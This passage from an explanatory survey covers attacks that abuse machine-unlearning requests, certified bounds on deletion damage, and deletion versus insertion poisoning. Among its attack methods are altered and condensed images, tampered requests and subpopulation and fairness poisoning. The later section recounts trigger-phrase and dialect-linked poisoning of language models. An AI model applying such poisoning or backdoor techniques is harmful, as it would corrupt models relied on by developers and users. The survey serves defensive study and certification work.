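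With 10,000 training points and ε = 0.5, that is about 200 points, or 2% of the data. An update can therefore be exact on genuine points and still fail completely on altered ones, so the developer has to check what each request contains.

### Attacks on a service that holds no training data

Hu and colleagues study a setting where such checks are difficult. A company trains a model and hands it to a cloud service, which keeps a test set but no training data. Users who want their data unlearned upload it again. The attacker can send inputs to the model and see the probability it gives each class, which is much weaker access than running trial updates.

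Their simplest attack blends each image with one from another class. When the service unlearned 2,000 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images blended with cats, accuracy on cats fell by up to 8.1 percentage points more than with unaltered aeroplane images. With 400 images, the extra fall was at most 1.4 points. Blending had no measurable effect on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

A stronger attack, called pushing, makes small changes that move each image close to the model's decision boundary or just across it. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.8% before unlearning. Unlearning 400 unaltered aeroplanes reduced it to 79.3%, while unlearning versions moved close to the boundary reduced it to 73.5%. Altering the images therefore accounted for 5.8 points of the 6.3-point fall. Accuracy fell most on aeroplanes, to about 30%, compared with about 82% after unlearning the unaltered images.

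The effect depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, pushing lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points more than normal unlearning did, even when the attacker altered half of a class.

### Getting past a check on stored data

A developer who keeps copies or fingerprints of the training data can check each request against them. An exact hash changes if even one pixel changes, so it would reject an altered image, but it would also reject an honest user's photograph that a program had compressed again. Huang and colleagues therefore tested looser fingerprints that allow for ordinary JPEG compression. These worked fairly well against unrestricted alterations. When the attacker limited the size of the changes, most of the checks did worse than chance, because the altered images were closer to the originals than the honest compressed copies were.

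Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, get past even an exact hash by preparing the data before training. Their attacker makes a few condensed images, synthetic pictures designed to carry the information of many real ones. The attacker adjusts their pixels until their average internal representation, across many randomly drawn networks, matches that of the real images. The attacker then contributes these pictures to the training set and later asks to delete exactly the same files. This isn't subtractive poisoning, because the attacker first adds data.

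In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker knew the training data and contributed ten condensed images per class, about 0.2% of the training set. The network's test accuracy before unlearning was 89.5%.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after deleting ordinary images | Accuracy after deleting condensed images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| First-order | 89.3% | 67.4% |
| Second-order | 89.6% | 57.5% |
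| Amnesiac | 86.0% | 10.3% |

The algorithm error accounts for the whole fall in accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiments, which ranges from about 20 points with gradient ascent to 79 with amnesiac unlearning. To show that the condensed images don't harm training, Ma and colleagues trained a network without them, and it reached 89.7%, slightly better than the original accuracy. This is in effect the result of retraining after the deletions. The data loss is therefore about zero, because the ordinary images still contain the information that the condensed ones summarise. This contradicts Ma and colleagues' explanation that accuracy falls because the condensed images hold a lot of information, which the model inevitably loses when it unlearns them.

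In the same comparison on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, networks trained with and without the condensed images differ by less than half a point. Ma and colleagues tested only approximate unlearning, so their attack is strong evidence against those updates but not against deletion itself. They suggest that developers check accuracy on a validation set after each update and investigate any large drop. A developer who found one could discard the update and retrain.

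### Turning deletions into modifications

Zhao and colleagues' sequential attack also depends on altered requests. The attacker owns no training data and interferes with other people's requests as they arrive. The attacker can change a "Delete" instruction to "Modify", so that the record stays in the training data with small changes chosen by the attacker. They can also alter the contents of genuine requests to add or modify data.

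The attacker aims to move the model's weights towards those of a target model that suits them, while changing as few requests as possible. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy to decide which requests to change and how. Across 300 requests with first-order unlearning, the distance to the target weights fell steadily on a synthetic dataset, Adult and two MNIST digits. Random changes didn't have this effect.

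The attacker in these experiments prevents deletions and puts altered data in their place, so the results aren't evidence about choosing which points to delete. The experiments also measure distance between weights, which doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost. Retraining wouldn't undo this harm, since the altered records would still be in the dataset. The developer would instead have to make sure that each instruction arrived unaltered.

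### What retraining on verified records changes

A developer can make altered requests harmless by using them only to identify stored records. Huang and colleagues propose unlearning the stored training image closest to each requested one, so the update never uses the attacker's pixels. The developer should check who owns the record, because a loose match could delete someone else's data.

Verifying deletion requests isn't enough to prevent damage when the unlearning method is approximate. The ten genuine images in *Unlearn and Burn* would pass any check on their contents, and so would Ma and colleagues' condensed images. If the developer also retrains from scratch, the result depends only on the retained data, and the average algorithm error is zero. But retraining requires keeping the training data, so Hu and colleagues' cloud service could not do it.

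Retraining on verified records doesn't reduce the data loss from deleting well-chosen genuine points. Suppose someone asks the developer in the example with the 0s and 5s to delete a 45, which was never in the dataset. A second-order update made without checking for the record would move the mean from 1 to −3.4. Checking the stored records would stop this request, but not the request to delete the two genuine 5s.

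## What limits can be proved on the damage from a given number of deletions?

A certificate is a proof that no forget set of a given size can do more than a stated amount of harm. An attack can't establish such a limit, because it shows only that a given number of deletions can do at least a certain amount of harm.

Researchers often choose a specific harm, such as one flipped prediction, and ask how many deletions are needed to cause it. If an attack flips the prediction with 110 deletions and a certificate proves that fewer than 29 cannot, the smallest set that flips it has between 29 and 110 points. A low certified bound may mean that the model is fragile, or only that the proof is too loose to give a higher one.

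### How far the weights can move

Zhao and colleagues state a bound for models whose loss has two properties. The loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the weights a distance d changes the loss on any one point by at most Ld. It is M-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere by at least M, so that moving a distance d from the minimum raises the average loss by at least Md²/2. Let θ̂ be the best weights for all N training points and θ̂₋S the best weights without the forget set S. Then

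**‖θ̂ − θ̂₋S‖ ≤ 2L|S| / (MN).**

Let d be the distance on the left side of the bound. The total loss on all N points is at least NMd²/2 higher at the new weights than at the old ones. The total loss on the retained points doesn't rise, because the new weights minimize it. The total loss on the deleted points must therefore rise by at least NMd²/2, but it can rise by at most |S|Ld. So NMd²/2 is at most |S|Ld, and rearranging gives the bound.

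With L = 1, M = 0.1, N = 10,000 and 100 deletions, the weights can move by at most 0.2. If the model is a logistic regression whose inputs have length at most 1, no score can change by more than 0.2. Any input with a predicted probability below 45% or above 55% therefore keeps its label, whichever 100 points the attacker chooses.

The limit depends heavily on M, which usually comes from a penalty on large weights. With M = 0.001, the limit is 20 instead of 0.2 and rules out almost nothing. A developer can raise M by strengthening the penalty, but the model will fit the data less closely. The two conditions can both hold only if the weights stay within a bounded region, because a strongly convex loss otherwise gets steeper without limit.

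The bound doesn't cover deep networks, because their loss curves downwards in places and so no positive M exists.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

A developer can prove a limit on the damage to deep networks by using the training method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). It divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Deleting a point changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

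Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 32 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and four for other classes. At worst, one deletion moves a vote from "cat" to "dog". After eight deletions, "cat" still leads by at least 24 to 22, but a ninth could produce a tie at 23. The method gives ties to the class with the lower number, so the certificate is nine deletions if that class is "cat" and eight if it is "dog". In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead, rounded down, where any rival that would win a tie is first given an extra vote.

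The proof requires that deleting one point never moves another to a different part, so Levine and Feizi assign each point by a hash, a number calculated from the point alone (for images, the sum of the pixel values). They also sort the points and fix the random seeds to make training repeatable. Otherwise, retraining everything could change all the votes by chance.

A developer who retrains only the affected models doesn't need fixed seeds, since the other models' votes don't change. The same counting argument then applies to SISA if its models decide by majority vote. With 20 shards, however, no certificate could cover more than ten deletions. The argument also applies to approximate unlearning and altered requests if each request changes only one model. Ten altered images, which can ruin a single network, could then change at most ten votes.

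Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of images of German road signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still guaranteed to get the correct label.

| Dataset (training images) | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
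| | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The number of certified deletions can never exceed half the number of models, so a developer needs many models to certify many deletions. But with more models, each one is trained on fewer images. On MNIST, going from 1,200 models to 3,000 lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and certifies a few more deletions. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 lowers both accuracy and the number of certified deletions.

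The guarantee covers only nine deletions, or 0.018% of CIFAR-10, and it lowers accuracy considerably. The protected model is 70% accurate, whereas Cianfarani and Cohen's ordinary network reached about 88% with half as many pictures.

The worst possible damage is probably smaller than the certificate allows. The certificate assumes that one well-chosen deletion can flip any model's vote, even though each of the 50 models learned from about 1,000 pictures. It also treats each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose every deletion to change that image's result. A real attacker has to submit one forget set for all inputs, so overall accuracy after nine deletions would probably stay well above 50%.

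Levine and Feizi also report much larger certificates against changed labels, such as 392 label changes on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. These don't apply to deletions because all the models in that version share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, so deleting one image could affect every vote.

### Later voting schemes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training point in several models instead of one. A deletion can then change several votes, but the hash fixes which models a point reaches, and an attacker will rarely find a point whose models all vote for the winning class. A certificate that accounts for this can be larger.

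Better voting schemes may not improve the provable limits much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict well, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n harmful ones. If this unproven conjecture holds, partition voting and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as they use the most data-efficient learner. The small figure for CIFAR-10 would then be due more to the number of pictures a network needs than to the voting scheme.

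Another approach, bagging, trains each model on an independently drawn random subset. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging's guarantees as probabilistic, because the developer can train only a sample of the possible models. The paper also mentions Hash Bagging, which tries to improve the guarantee for many inputs taken together.

### Smoothing over random versions of the data

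Bagging resembles randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many randomly altered versions of the data. If the random alterations are large compared with the attacker's, the attacker can shift the result only slightly. The kind of alteration determines what the certificate covers. According to Levine and Feizi, Rosenfeld and colleagues randomly flip training labels, which protects against changed labels, while Weber and colleagues add noise to the training inputs, which protects against small changes to existing records. Neither certificate covers missing records, so the natural alteration for deletions is to leave out most of the data at random, as bagging does.

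A calculation shows how strong such a certificate could be. Suppose each model trains on 1,000 of 50,000 points, and across all possible subsets of that size, 64% of the models vote for "cat" and 28% for "dog". After r deletions, the remaining subsets are those that contained none of the deleted points, about 0.98^r of the original number. In the worst case, every lost model had voted for "cat", so "cat" still wins as long as the fraction lost, 1 − 0.98^r, is less than 0.36, the original gap between the vote shares. That holds for up to 22 deletions, compared with eight or nine for partition voting with the same vote shares.

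The certificate is larger because deletions here remove votes instead of moving them to a rival. A developer who uses partition voting could get a similar gain by discarding each affected model instead of retraining it. "Cat" would then still lead "dog" by 15 votes to 14 after 17 deletions. But each request could remove a model from the ensemble, and ordinary requests would use up the ensemble too.

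### Ordinary decision trees

Voting makes a model easier to certify by changing how the developer trains it. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) shows how to certify decision trees trained in the usual way. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives it the most common label among the training points with the same answers. The paper's tool, Antidote, tries to prove that a tree's label for one input stays the same whichever n training points are missing. The paper treats the missing points as ones an attacker may have added, but the proof applies directly to deletion requests because it is about removing points.

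In one published example, a decision tree is trained on 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The best single question for separating the labels is whether a number is at most 10, so the tree splits the numbers there. Of the nine numbers that are at most 10, seven are white and two are black. The other four numbers are all black. The tree therefore labels the number 5 white, the majority label on its side of the split. Checking by retraining that up to two deletions can't change this label would require 92 trees.

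Antidote works with counts instead. It first shows that the same question remains a best choice whichever two points are deleted. (Where several questions could be best, it follows all of them.) It then computes the range for the share of white points among the numbers up to 10. The share runs from 5/7, if both deleted points are white, to 1, if both are black. It always exceeds a half, so the label of 5 can't change.

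Drews and colleagues also tried Antidote on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. A tree with two levels of questions was 97.6% accurate. For 38 of 100 test digits, Antidote proved that no set of up to 64 deletions, about 0.5% of the data, could change the tree's answer. There are more than 10^174 such sets. Successful proofs took about 800 seconds on average. Certification doesn't reduce accuracy, because the tree is an ordinary one.

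The other 62 digits may or may not be vulnerable. Antidote never certifies a fragile prediction, but it can fail to certify a robust one because its ranges are wider than the true ones or because it runs out of time or memory. Running time rises steeply with the depth of the tree. On a black-and-white version of the digits, again with up to 64 deletions, the average time was 0.3 seconds for one level of questions and 933 seconds for four. With greyscale images and three levels, every attempt reached the one-hour limit, even for deletions of 0.05% of the data.

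### Upper and lower limits for linear regression

Linear regression allows the closest comparison between attacks and certificates, because researchers have run both on the same data. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) studies how many points must be removed to bring one coefficient to zero. It allows fractions of points to be removed, which can only make the task easier, so a lower limit on the number removed also holds when points must be removed whole.

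The problem is hard because the best points to remove depend on the other coefficients, which change as points are removed. If those coefficients are fixed, finding the smallest removal is a linear program, a kind of problem computers solve quickly. One of Moitra and Rohatgi's two methods tries many values of those coefficients and keeps the smallest removal it finds, which gives an upper limit on how large the smallest removal can be. The other divides all possible values into regions and proves a lower limit for each, which gives a lower limit overall.

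They applied both methods to house prices in 506 districts of Boston, using every ordered pair of 13 features. In 116 of the 156 regressions, the upper limit was at most twice the lower one. Some effects vanished after fewer than ten deletions, while others were certain to remain even if more than half the data were deleted.

In the same comparison, greedy search overestimated the necessary deletions by a factor of more than three for one regression, which estimated how zoning for large plots affects prices, adjusting for crime. Greedy search removed 90% of the districts before the effect vanished, so the result looked extremely robust. Moitra and Rohatgi's search eliminated the effect by removing only 27%, and they proved that at least 8% had to be removed. The 27% were the districts with any such zoning, all of which had little crime.

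These methods work only when the model has few inputs. Moitra and Rohatgi prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, the time needed to compute an exact answer must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents methods that handle hundreds of inputs by accepting a looser limit.

Their idea is easiest to see with a single slope. Let T be the sum of x² over all points, W(S) the deleted points' total pull on the slope, and q(S) their share of T. Removing S lowers the slope by exactly

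**W(S)/T + [W(S)/T] · q(S)/(1 − q(S)).**

The first term is the sum of the influence scores, so sorting the scores finds its maximum. The second is the correction that the scores leave out. The certificate takes the largest possible pull and the largest possible share separately and combines them, rather than searching for the set that maximises the correction.

In the earlier example of a line fitted to twelve points, the largest pull from one point is 0.35 and the largest share is 0.45. The correction is therefore at most 0.35 × 0.45/0.55, or 0.29. Adding this to 0.35 shows that no single deletion can lower the slope by more than 0.64. The certificate's limit is higher than the actual largest drop, 0.55, because the largest pull and the largest share belong to different points.

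The general version, ACRE, does the same with matrices. It fails when the inputs include categories, such as a yes-or-no column for each country. Deleting every record from one country leaves no data for estimating that column's effect, and the correction then has no finite limit. An extended version, OHARE, first adjusts for the categories, then uses a knapsack-style calculation to put an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve by dividing the deletions among the categories.

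Rubinstein and Hopkins ran OHARE on 14 regressions from three economics studies. The table shows six of the regressions. An attack here is a set of data points whose removal flips the sign of the main estimate.

| Regression | Data points | Smallest attack found | Fewest deletions not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures in dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Progresa, non-poor neighbours, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
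| Progresa, non-poor neighbours, period 10 | 4,191 | 26 | 20 |
| Progresa, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |
| Oregon Medicaid, total days in good health | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

In one case, five deletions flip the sign and provably no four can. Across all 14 regressions, the smallest known attack is between 1 and 3.8 times the certificate. This ratio is above three for every Oregon regression, so an attacker might need far fewer people than the known attacks use. But the certificate rules out reversing those results by deleting only a handful of people.

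Rubinstein and Hopkins report one direct comparison between ACRE and an earlier algorithm by Freund and Hopkins. On artificial data with 4,000 points and 50 inputs, ACRE's limit nearly matched the damage from the best attack, while the earlier algorithm's limit was too loose to be useful.

The longest of the 14 runs took under ten minutes on one processor core, but memory is a problem for large datasets. The program stores three tables with an entry for every pair of records. With a million records, each table would hold a trillion numbers and take up about eight terabytes.

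The same method can certify a single prediction from a linear regression, which is closer to the attacker's problem than certifying the sign of a coefficient. It doesn't yet cover logistic regression, which Rubinstein and Hopkins list as future work.

### When is an influential set unusual?

A developer can't use a limit on influence to judge how much influence is normal. Every dataset has a most influential set of data points, and its influence will look large simply because it is the maximum over so many sets. *Testing Most Influential Sets* provides a statistical test for linear regression that checks whether this maximum is larger than sampling variation would produce.

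The test uses extreme value theory. If the data rarely contain extreme values, or if the set grows slowly with the dataset, the maximum influence follows a Gumbel distribution, in which very large values are rare. If the set has a fixed size and the data have heavy tails, the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, in which very large values are much more common. To estimate the distribution, the analyst sets the suspicious points aside, splits the rest into blocks, finds the most influential set in each block and fits the distribution to the influences of these sets. After a correction for block size, the fitted distribution gives the probability of an influence at least as large as the observed one.

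| Dataset (data points) | Points removed | Coefficient before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School (20,800) | 77 | −0.041 to 0.112 | Within normal variation |
| | 17 | −0.041 to −0.022 | Excessive (p = 0.019) |
| Adult (32,561) | 325 | 0.062 to 0.021 | Within normal variation |
| Boston Housing (506) | 6 | −0.108 to −0.035 | Excessive (p = 0.001) |

The Law School results show why the test can't replace a certificate. Removing 77 people reverses the sign of the coefficient but isn't excessive by the test, while removing 17 is excessive even though it does less harm. An attacker cares about the size of the effect, and a harmful set's effect can easily fall within normal sampling variation.

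The test is more useful for deciding which records to inspect. In data on 1,295 sparrows, removing one bird changed the estimated relation between leg and head length from 0.011 to 0.219. The bird's two measurements may have been swapped, and they fit the rest of the data well when swapped back. Correcting such an error would also keep one record from having such a large effect on the result.

The theory assumes that the inputs are independent of the residuals, which may not be true of real data. The test also uses greedy search to find the most influential set in each block. If the search misses that set, the test underestimates normal influence and may flag too many sets.

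Because the test evaluates the dataset rather than the deletion requests, a developer who suspects that someone chose a batch of requests to cause harm would need to compare the influence of that batch with the influence of random sets of the same size.

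## Is deleting data more or less harmful than inserting poisoned data?

In ordinary training, whether deleting or inserting data does more harm depends on what the training data already contain and what the system will accept. The difference can be large, although voting certificates treat an inserted point and a deleted one alike.

### The effect on an average

A mean is the simplest model to compare them on. Let u be the mean of n numbers. If an attacker deletes a share e of the numbers, and the deleted ones have mean m, the total falls from nu to nu − enm and (1 − e)n numbers remain. The new mean is (u − em)/(1 − e), a shift of

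**−e(m − u)/(1 − e).**

If the attacker instead inserts en new numbers, all equal to x, the new mean is (u + ex)/(1 + e), a shift of

**e(x − u)/(1 + e).**

When m and x are equally far from the mean, deletion has a slightly larger effect because it leaves a smaller dataset. But m has to be the mean of numbers already in the data, while x can be anything. The table compares the two for a dataset of fifty 0s and fifty 1s.

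| Attack | New mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Delete five 1s | 0.474 |
| Insert five 0s | 0.476 |
| Replace five 1s with 0s | 0.45 |
| Insert five values of −10 | 0 |

If a dataset consists of fifty 1s and some 0s, an attacker would have to delete all the 1s to lower the mean to 0, but could get the same result by inserting a single −50. If every number is 1, deletion can't change the mean, but inserting five 0s into a hundred 1s lowers it to 0.952.

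Deletion is more harmful than insertion when the data the attacker targets are rare. Suppose a dataset has ninety-five 0s and five 1s, with a mean of 0.05. Deleting the five 1s lowers the mean to 0. Inserting five 0s lowers it only to 0.048, and no number of inserted 0s would lower it to 0.

A deletion attacker can only remove records already in the data, while an insertion attacker can add any record the system accepts. If the system rejected numbers outside the range 0 to 1, it would block the −10s, and insertion would be slightly weaker than deletion in the table.

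### Additive and subtractive contamination

In robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from data that someone may have corrupted, insertion is called additive contamination and deletion is called subtractive contamination. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), a subtractive attacker has a deletion budget and may remove any points they like, up to a fixed share of the sample. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), an additive attacker with a budget of η can add nη/(1 − η) points to n genuine ones, so η is a share of the final dataset. With 100 genuine points, a 5% budget allows about five deletions or five insertions, but a 50% budget allows 50 deletions or 100 insertions.

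In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) define additive contamination (inserting data) and subtractive contamination (deleting data) by how much each can change a value's probability. Additive contamination at level ε leaves each value with at least 1 − ε times its original probability. Subtractive contamination leaves each value with at most 1 + ε times its original probability, so it cannot introduce a value that never occurred.

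One way to compare insertion and deletion is to measure how much data an analyst needs under each attack to decide reliably which of two known distributions produced a sample. A stronger attack increases the amount needed. Up to constant factors in that amount, insertion at level ε does at least as much harm as deletion at level ε, and no more than deletion at a level slightly above ε.

Extreme values give an attacker little advantage in this task because the best test limits how much any one observation can count, but ordinary training often has no such limit. The two attacks are also less closely matched than they seem, because a tiny increase in ε can sometimes greatly increase the amount of data needed, as Vallinayagam and colleagues show.

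On other tasks, deletion can be worse. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (*Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, 2024) study learners that estimate an unknown distribution from a given family. They prove that if clean samples are enough to learn any distribution in the family, learning is still possible after insertions, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the share of data inserted. They also prove that this guarantee can fail after deletions.

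The counterexample starts with a family of distributions that no learner can learn from a finite number of samples. It then gives each distribution an extra value unique to that distribution, so a learner can identify the distribution once the value appears in the data. An attacker who deletes every copy of the value makes the task impossible again.

Insertions don't have this effect because they leave the genuine data in place. Ben-David and colleagues' learner tries every subset of a suitable size, at least one of which contains no inserted points, and selects the best of the resulting estimates. This would take far too long in practice, but no amount of computation could recover deleted values. The family is artificial, but in real data the few records from a small minority can matter in a similar way.

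### Resilience

A dataset that can withstand deletions also gives some protection against insertions. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) defines a dataset as (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if deleting up to a share ε of the data always leaves a mean within σ of μ. The fifty 0s and fifty 1s are (0.026, 5%)-resilient around 0.5, because the worst five deletions, all 1s or all 0s, move the mean by about 0.026.

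Steinhardt and colleagues use this property to limit the harm from insertions. Suppose the attacker has added five values of −10, making 105 numbers. The learner looks for any 100 that are (0.026, 5%)-resilient around some point and uses that point as its estimate, instead of averaging all 105. A set containing a −10 would not be resilient, since removing that one number would move the set's mean by about 0.1.

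Any set that passes shares at least 95 numbers with the original 100. The mean of these shared numbers is within 0.026 of both the learner's estimate and the original mean of 0.5, so the estimate is within 0.053 of the original mean. That limit is about twice as far as five deletions can move the ordinary mean, but much less than the 0.5 by which the five −10s moved it.

Searching all the subsets takes exponential time, although Steinhardt and colleagues give faster methods for some problems. This guarantee also requires that the inserted points make up less than half of the final dataset. An attacker who can double the dataset could insert a shifted copy of the original, and the learner could not tell which copy was real.

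Deletions can harm a small group even when they barely change the overall mean. In the hospital example, the 900 deletions remove only 1.8% of all records but 90% of the minority group's records.

### A label flip is a deletion plus an insertion

Changing a record's label from 1 to 0 has the same effect as deleting the record and inserting a copy labelled 0. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) makes the same point about modified data in general. In the example with the 0s and 1s, replacing five numbers moved the mean by 0.05, almost exactly the sum of the shifts from five deletions and five insertions.

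In logistic regression, the two halves can have very different strengths. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a training record's own label. The record's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, so deleting it removes a pull of that size. Inserting a copy with the opposite label adds a pull proportional to p in the direction the weights move after the deletion. Relabelling the record does both:

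**(1 − p) + p = 1.**

If the model gives a record's correct label a probability of p = 0.9, inserting a mislabelled copy is nine times as strong as deleting the original, and relabelling the record is ten times as strong as deleting it. If p = 0.2, so that the model gets the record wrong, deletion is four times as strong as insertion. These first-order estimates suggest that insertion is the better attack where the model fits the data well, and deletion is better where a record is an exception.

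### A comparison on the same data

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, compared relabelling with deletion on the same datasets, using logistic regression. For deletion, they used the refined search that Yang and colleagues had developed. The table shows the average number of training records each search selected to flip one prediction.

| Task (training records) | Deletions | Relabellings | Ratio |
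|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (21,120) | 440 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews (6,920) | 637 | 139 | 4.6 |
| Hate speech (9,632) | 412 | 49 | 8.3 |

Relabelling needed far fewer records, but each relabelling combines two changes. If it counts as two, the ratios fall to between 2.3 and 4.2.

Relabelling's advantage was also smaller when the training data contained mistakes. Yang, Xu and Yu gave 30% of the training records wrong labels and looked at test inputs that the model misclassified. Relabelling needed about half as many records as deletion on all three tasks. The formula for logistic regression may explain this, because wrong labels make a model less confident, and at p = 0.5 relabelling a record has only twice the effect of deleting it.

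The table gives the sizes of the sets that the searches returned, but retraining doesn't always flip the prediction. In a separate test with word counts as features, relabelling the selected film reviews and retraining flipped it only 72% of the time. The deletion count for film reviews is also much higher than Yang and colleagues had reported for the same search, which was 151 or 303 depending on the features. Different model settings could explain the gap. If the count were 151, relabelling would have almost no advantage over deletion on that task. The hate-speech result looks more reliable because its 412 deletions are close to the earlier figure of 415.

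This comparison doesn't measure pure insertion, which would require adding mislabelled copies while leaving the originals in place.

### Inserting data to harm one group

Suppose a model gives every member of a group the most common label among that group's training records, and a group has 20 correctly labelled records. Deleting all 20 leaves the model with only random guesses, so with two classes it is wrong half the time. Inserting 21 mislabelled records makes it wrong every time, as does relabelling 11 of the originals. In this example, insertion causes twice as many errors as deletion with about the same number of changes.

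*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tested insertion attacks on groups within real datasets. The attacker doesn't know the training set but has other data from the same source. In the simplest version, the attacker chooses a group of similar examples, takes members of that group from the other data, and adds them to the training set with a wrong label.

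On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training pictures, adding 126 pictures produced an error rate of 74% in one group, while accuracy outside that group stayed about the same. On UTKFace, a face dataset with 7,000 training pictures, adding 29 pictures raised the error rate in one group by 50 percentage points.

Both figures describe single groups, and the effect varies widely between groups. When Jagielski and colleagues added as many mislabelled records to Adult as the target group contained, the error rose by 47 points in the worst-hit group but by an average of 15 points across the ten worst-hit groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in Adult also differ greatly in their vulnerability to stronger insertion attacks.

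Feldman and Zhang's experiment on memorised examples offers a rough comparison for deletion. Removing about 2% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures lowered accuracy on 888 related test pictures by 27 points. The CIFAR-10 attack changed only 0.5% of the data, and the model then misclassified most of the target group.

However, we can't tell from these numbers which method is stronger. The datasets have different numbers of classes, and the 888 pictures came from many small groups instead of one. Only Jagielski and colleagues measured the damage on new pictures. In a fair test, researchers would choose one group before seeing any results, allow 126 deletions or 126 insertions, and retrain the same network after each attack.

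### Inserting data to make a model unfair

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) inserted poisoned data to make a model give favourable predictions to one group and unfavourable predictions to the other. They chose real records for which a substitute model's prediction didn't fit this pattern, then added copies with labels that did.

The experiments covered three datasets and four types of model. Adding as many records as the training set already contained raised the equalised-odds gap by between 0.16 and 0.83. The gap reached its maximum of 1 in four of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. Accuracy fell by at least 18 percentage points in 11 of the 12, so a developer would probably notice.

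An older insertion method in the same comparison was much harder to spot. It widened the gap by 0.34 against logistic regression on COMPAS while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points.

These increases are larger than the rise from 0.036 to about 0.11 in Qian and colleagues' main deletion example, but the two studies used different datasets and measures. Chan and Tong define the equalised-odds gap as the larger of the two differences in rates, which can be up to twice their average. They also doubled the training set, while Qian and colleagues do not state a deletion budget.

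Deletion could also produce the maximum gap, according to a calculation from Chan and Tong's published group sizes. In their COMPAS training data, an attacker would delete the 378 members of the favoured group with the unfavourable label and the 2,460 members of the other group with the favourable one. Every remaining label would then match the person's group, so a decision tree with access to group membership would need only one split, on group. The gap would be 1, and accuracy on similar people would be about 51%.

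The deletion attack would take 2,838 deletions, or 49% of the data, compared with 5,771 insertions in the published attack. The insertion attack may not have needed all of its records, so the comparison doesn't prove that deletion is more efficient. But it does show that the larger gaps published for insertion don't reflect a limit on what deletion can do. Most attackers couldn't realistically delete or insert that many records.

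### Behaviour that deletion cannot add

An attacker who inserts data can teach a model a response that nothing in the original data suggests. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which about 100 inserted examples made a language model fail whenever an input contained the phrase "Joe Biden". The paper's own experiments paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies. When these pairs made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, a small Llama model gave noticeably more toxic replies to prompts in that dialect, while its replies to Standard American English changed comparatively little.

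Deletion could produce such behaviour only if the data already contained a pattern to strengthen. In the cows and camels example, deleting the exceptions made the background decisive, but the background was already a useful cue.

Abbas and colleagues say that withholding training data typically makes a model less knowledgeable without adding incorrect behaviour. This is true of many gaps, such as those in a legal model trained without the documents on a particular statute. But a model with a gap may apply the wrong pattern instead of indicating uncertainty. The hospital's model, for example, would assess minority patients by the majority's symptoms.

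### What each attacker needs

| | Deletion requests | Inserted data |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Own them or recruit their owners | Create them and get the system to accept them |
| Knowledge of the data | Which records are in the training set | Similar data can be enough |
| Timing | After training, possibly after studying the model | Before training or retraining |
| Traces | The requests and the identities behind them | The inserted records themselves |
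| Repair | Collect replacement data | Remove the inserted records and retrain |

Abbas and colleagues describe withholding data as a threat from insiders or suppliers, since it usually requires some control over how a developer collects or selects data. A right to deletion gives outsiders some of that control over their own records. Inserting data is still easier to do at scale than deleting it. Jagielski and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit that at least three users had interacted with, so someone with a few accounts could have added pages. An attacker can also combine the two methods by contributing data to delete later, as in Ma and colleagues' attack with condensed images.

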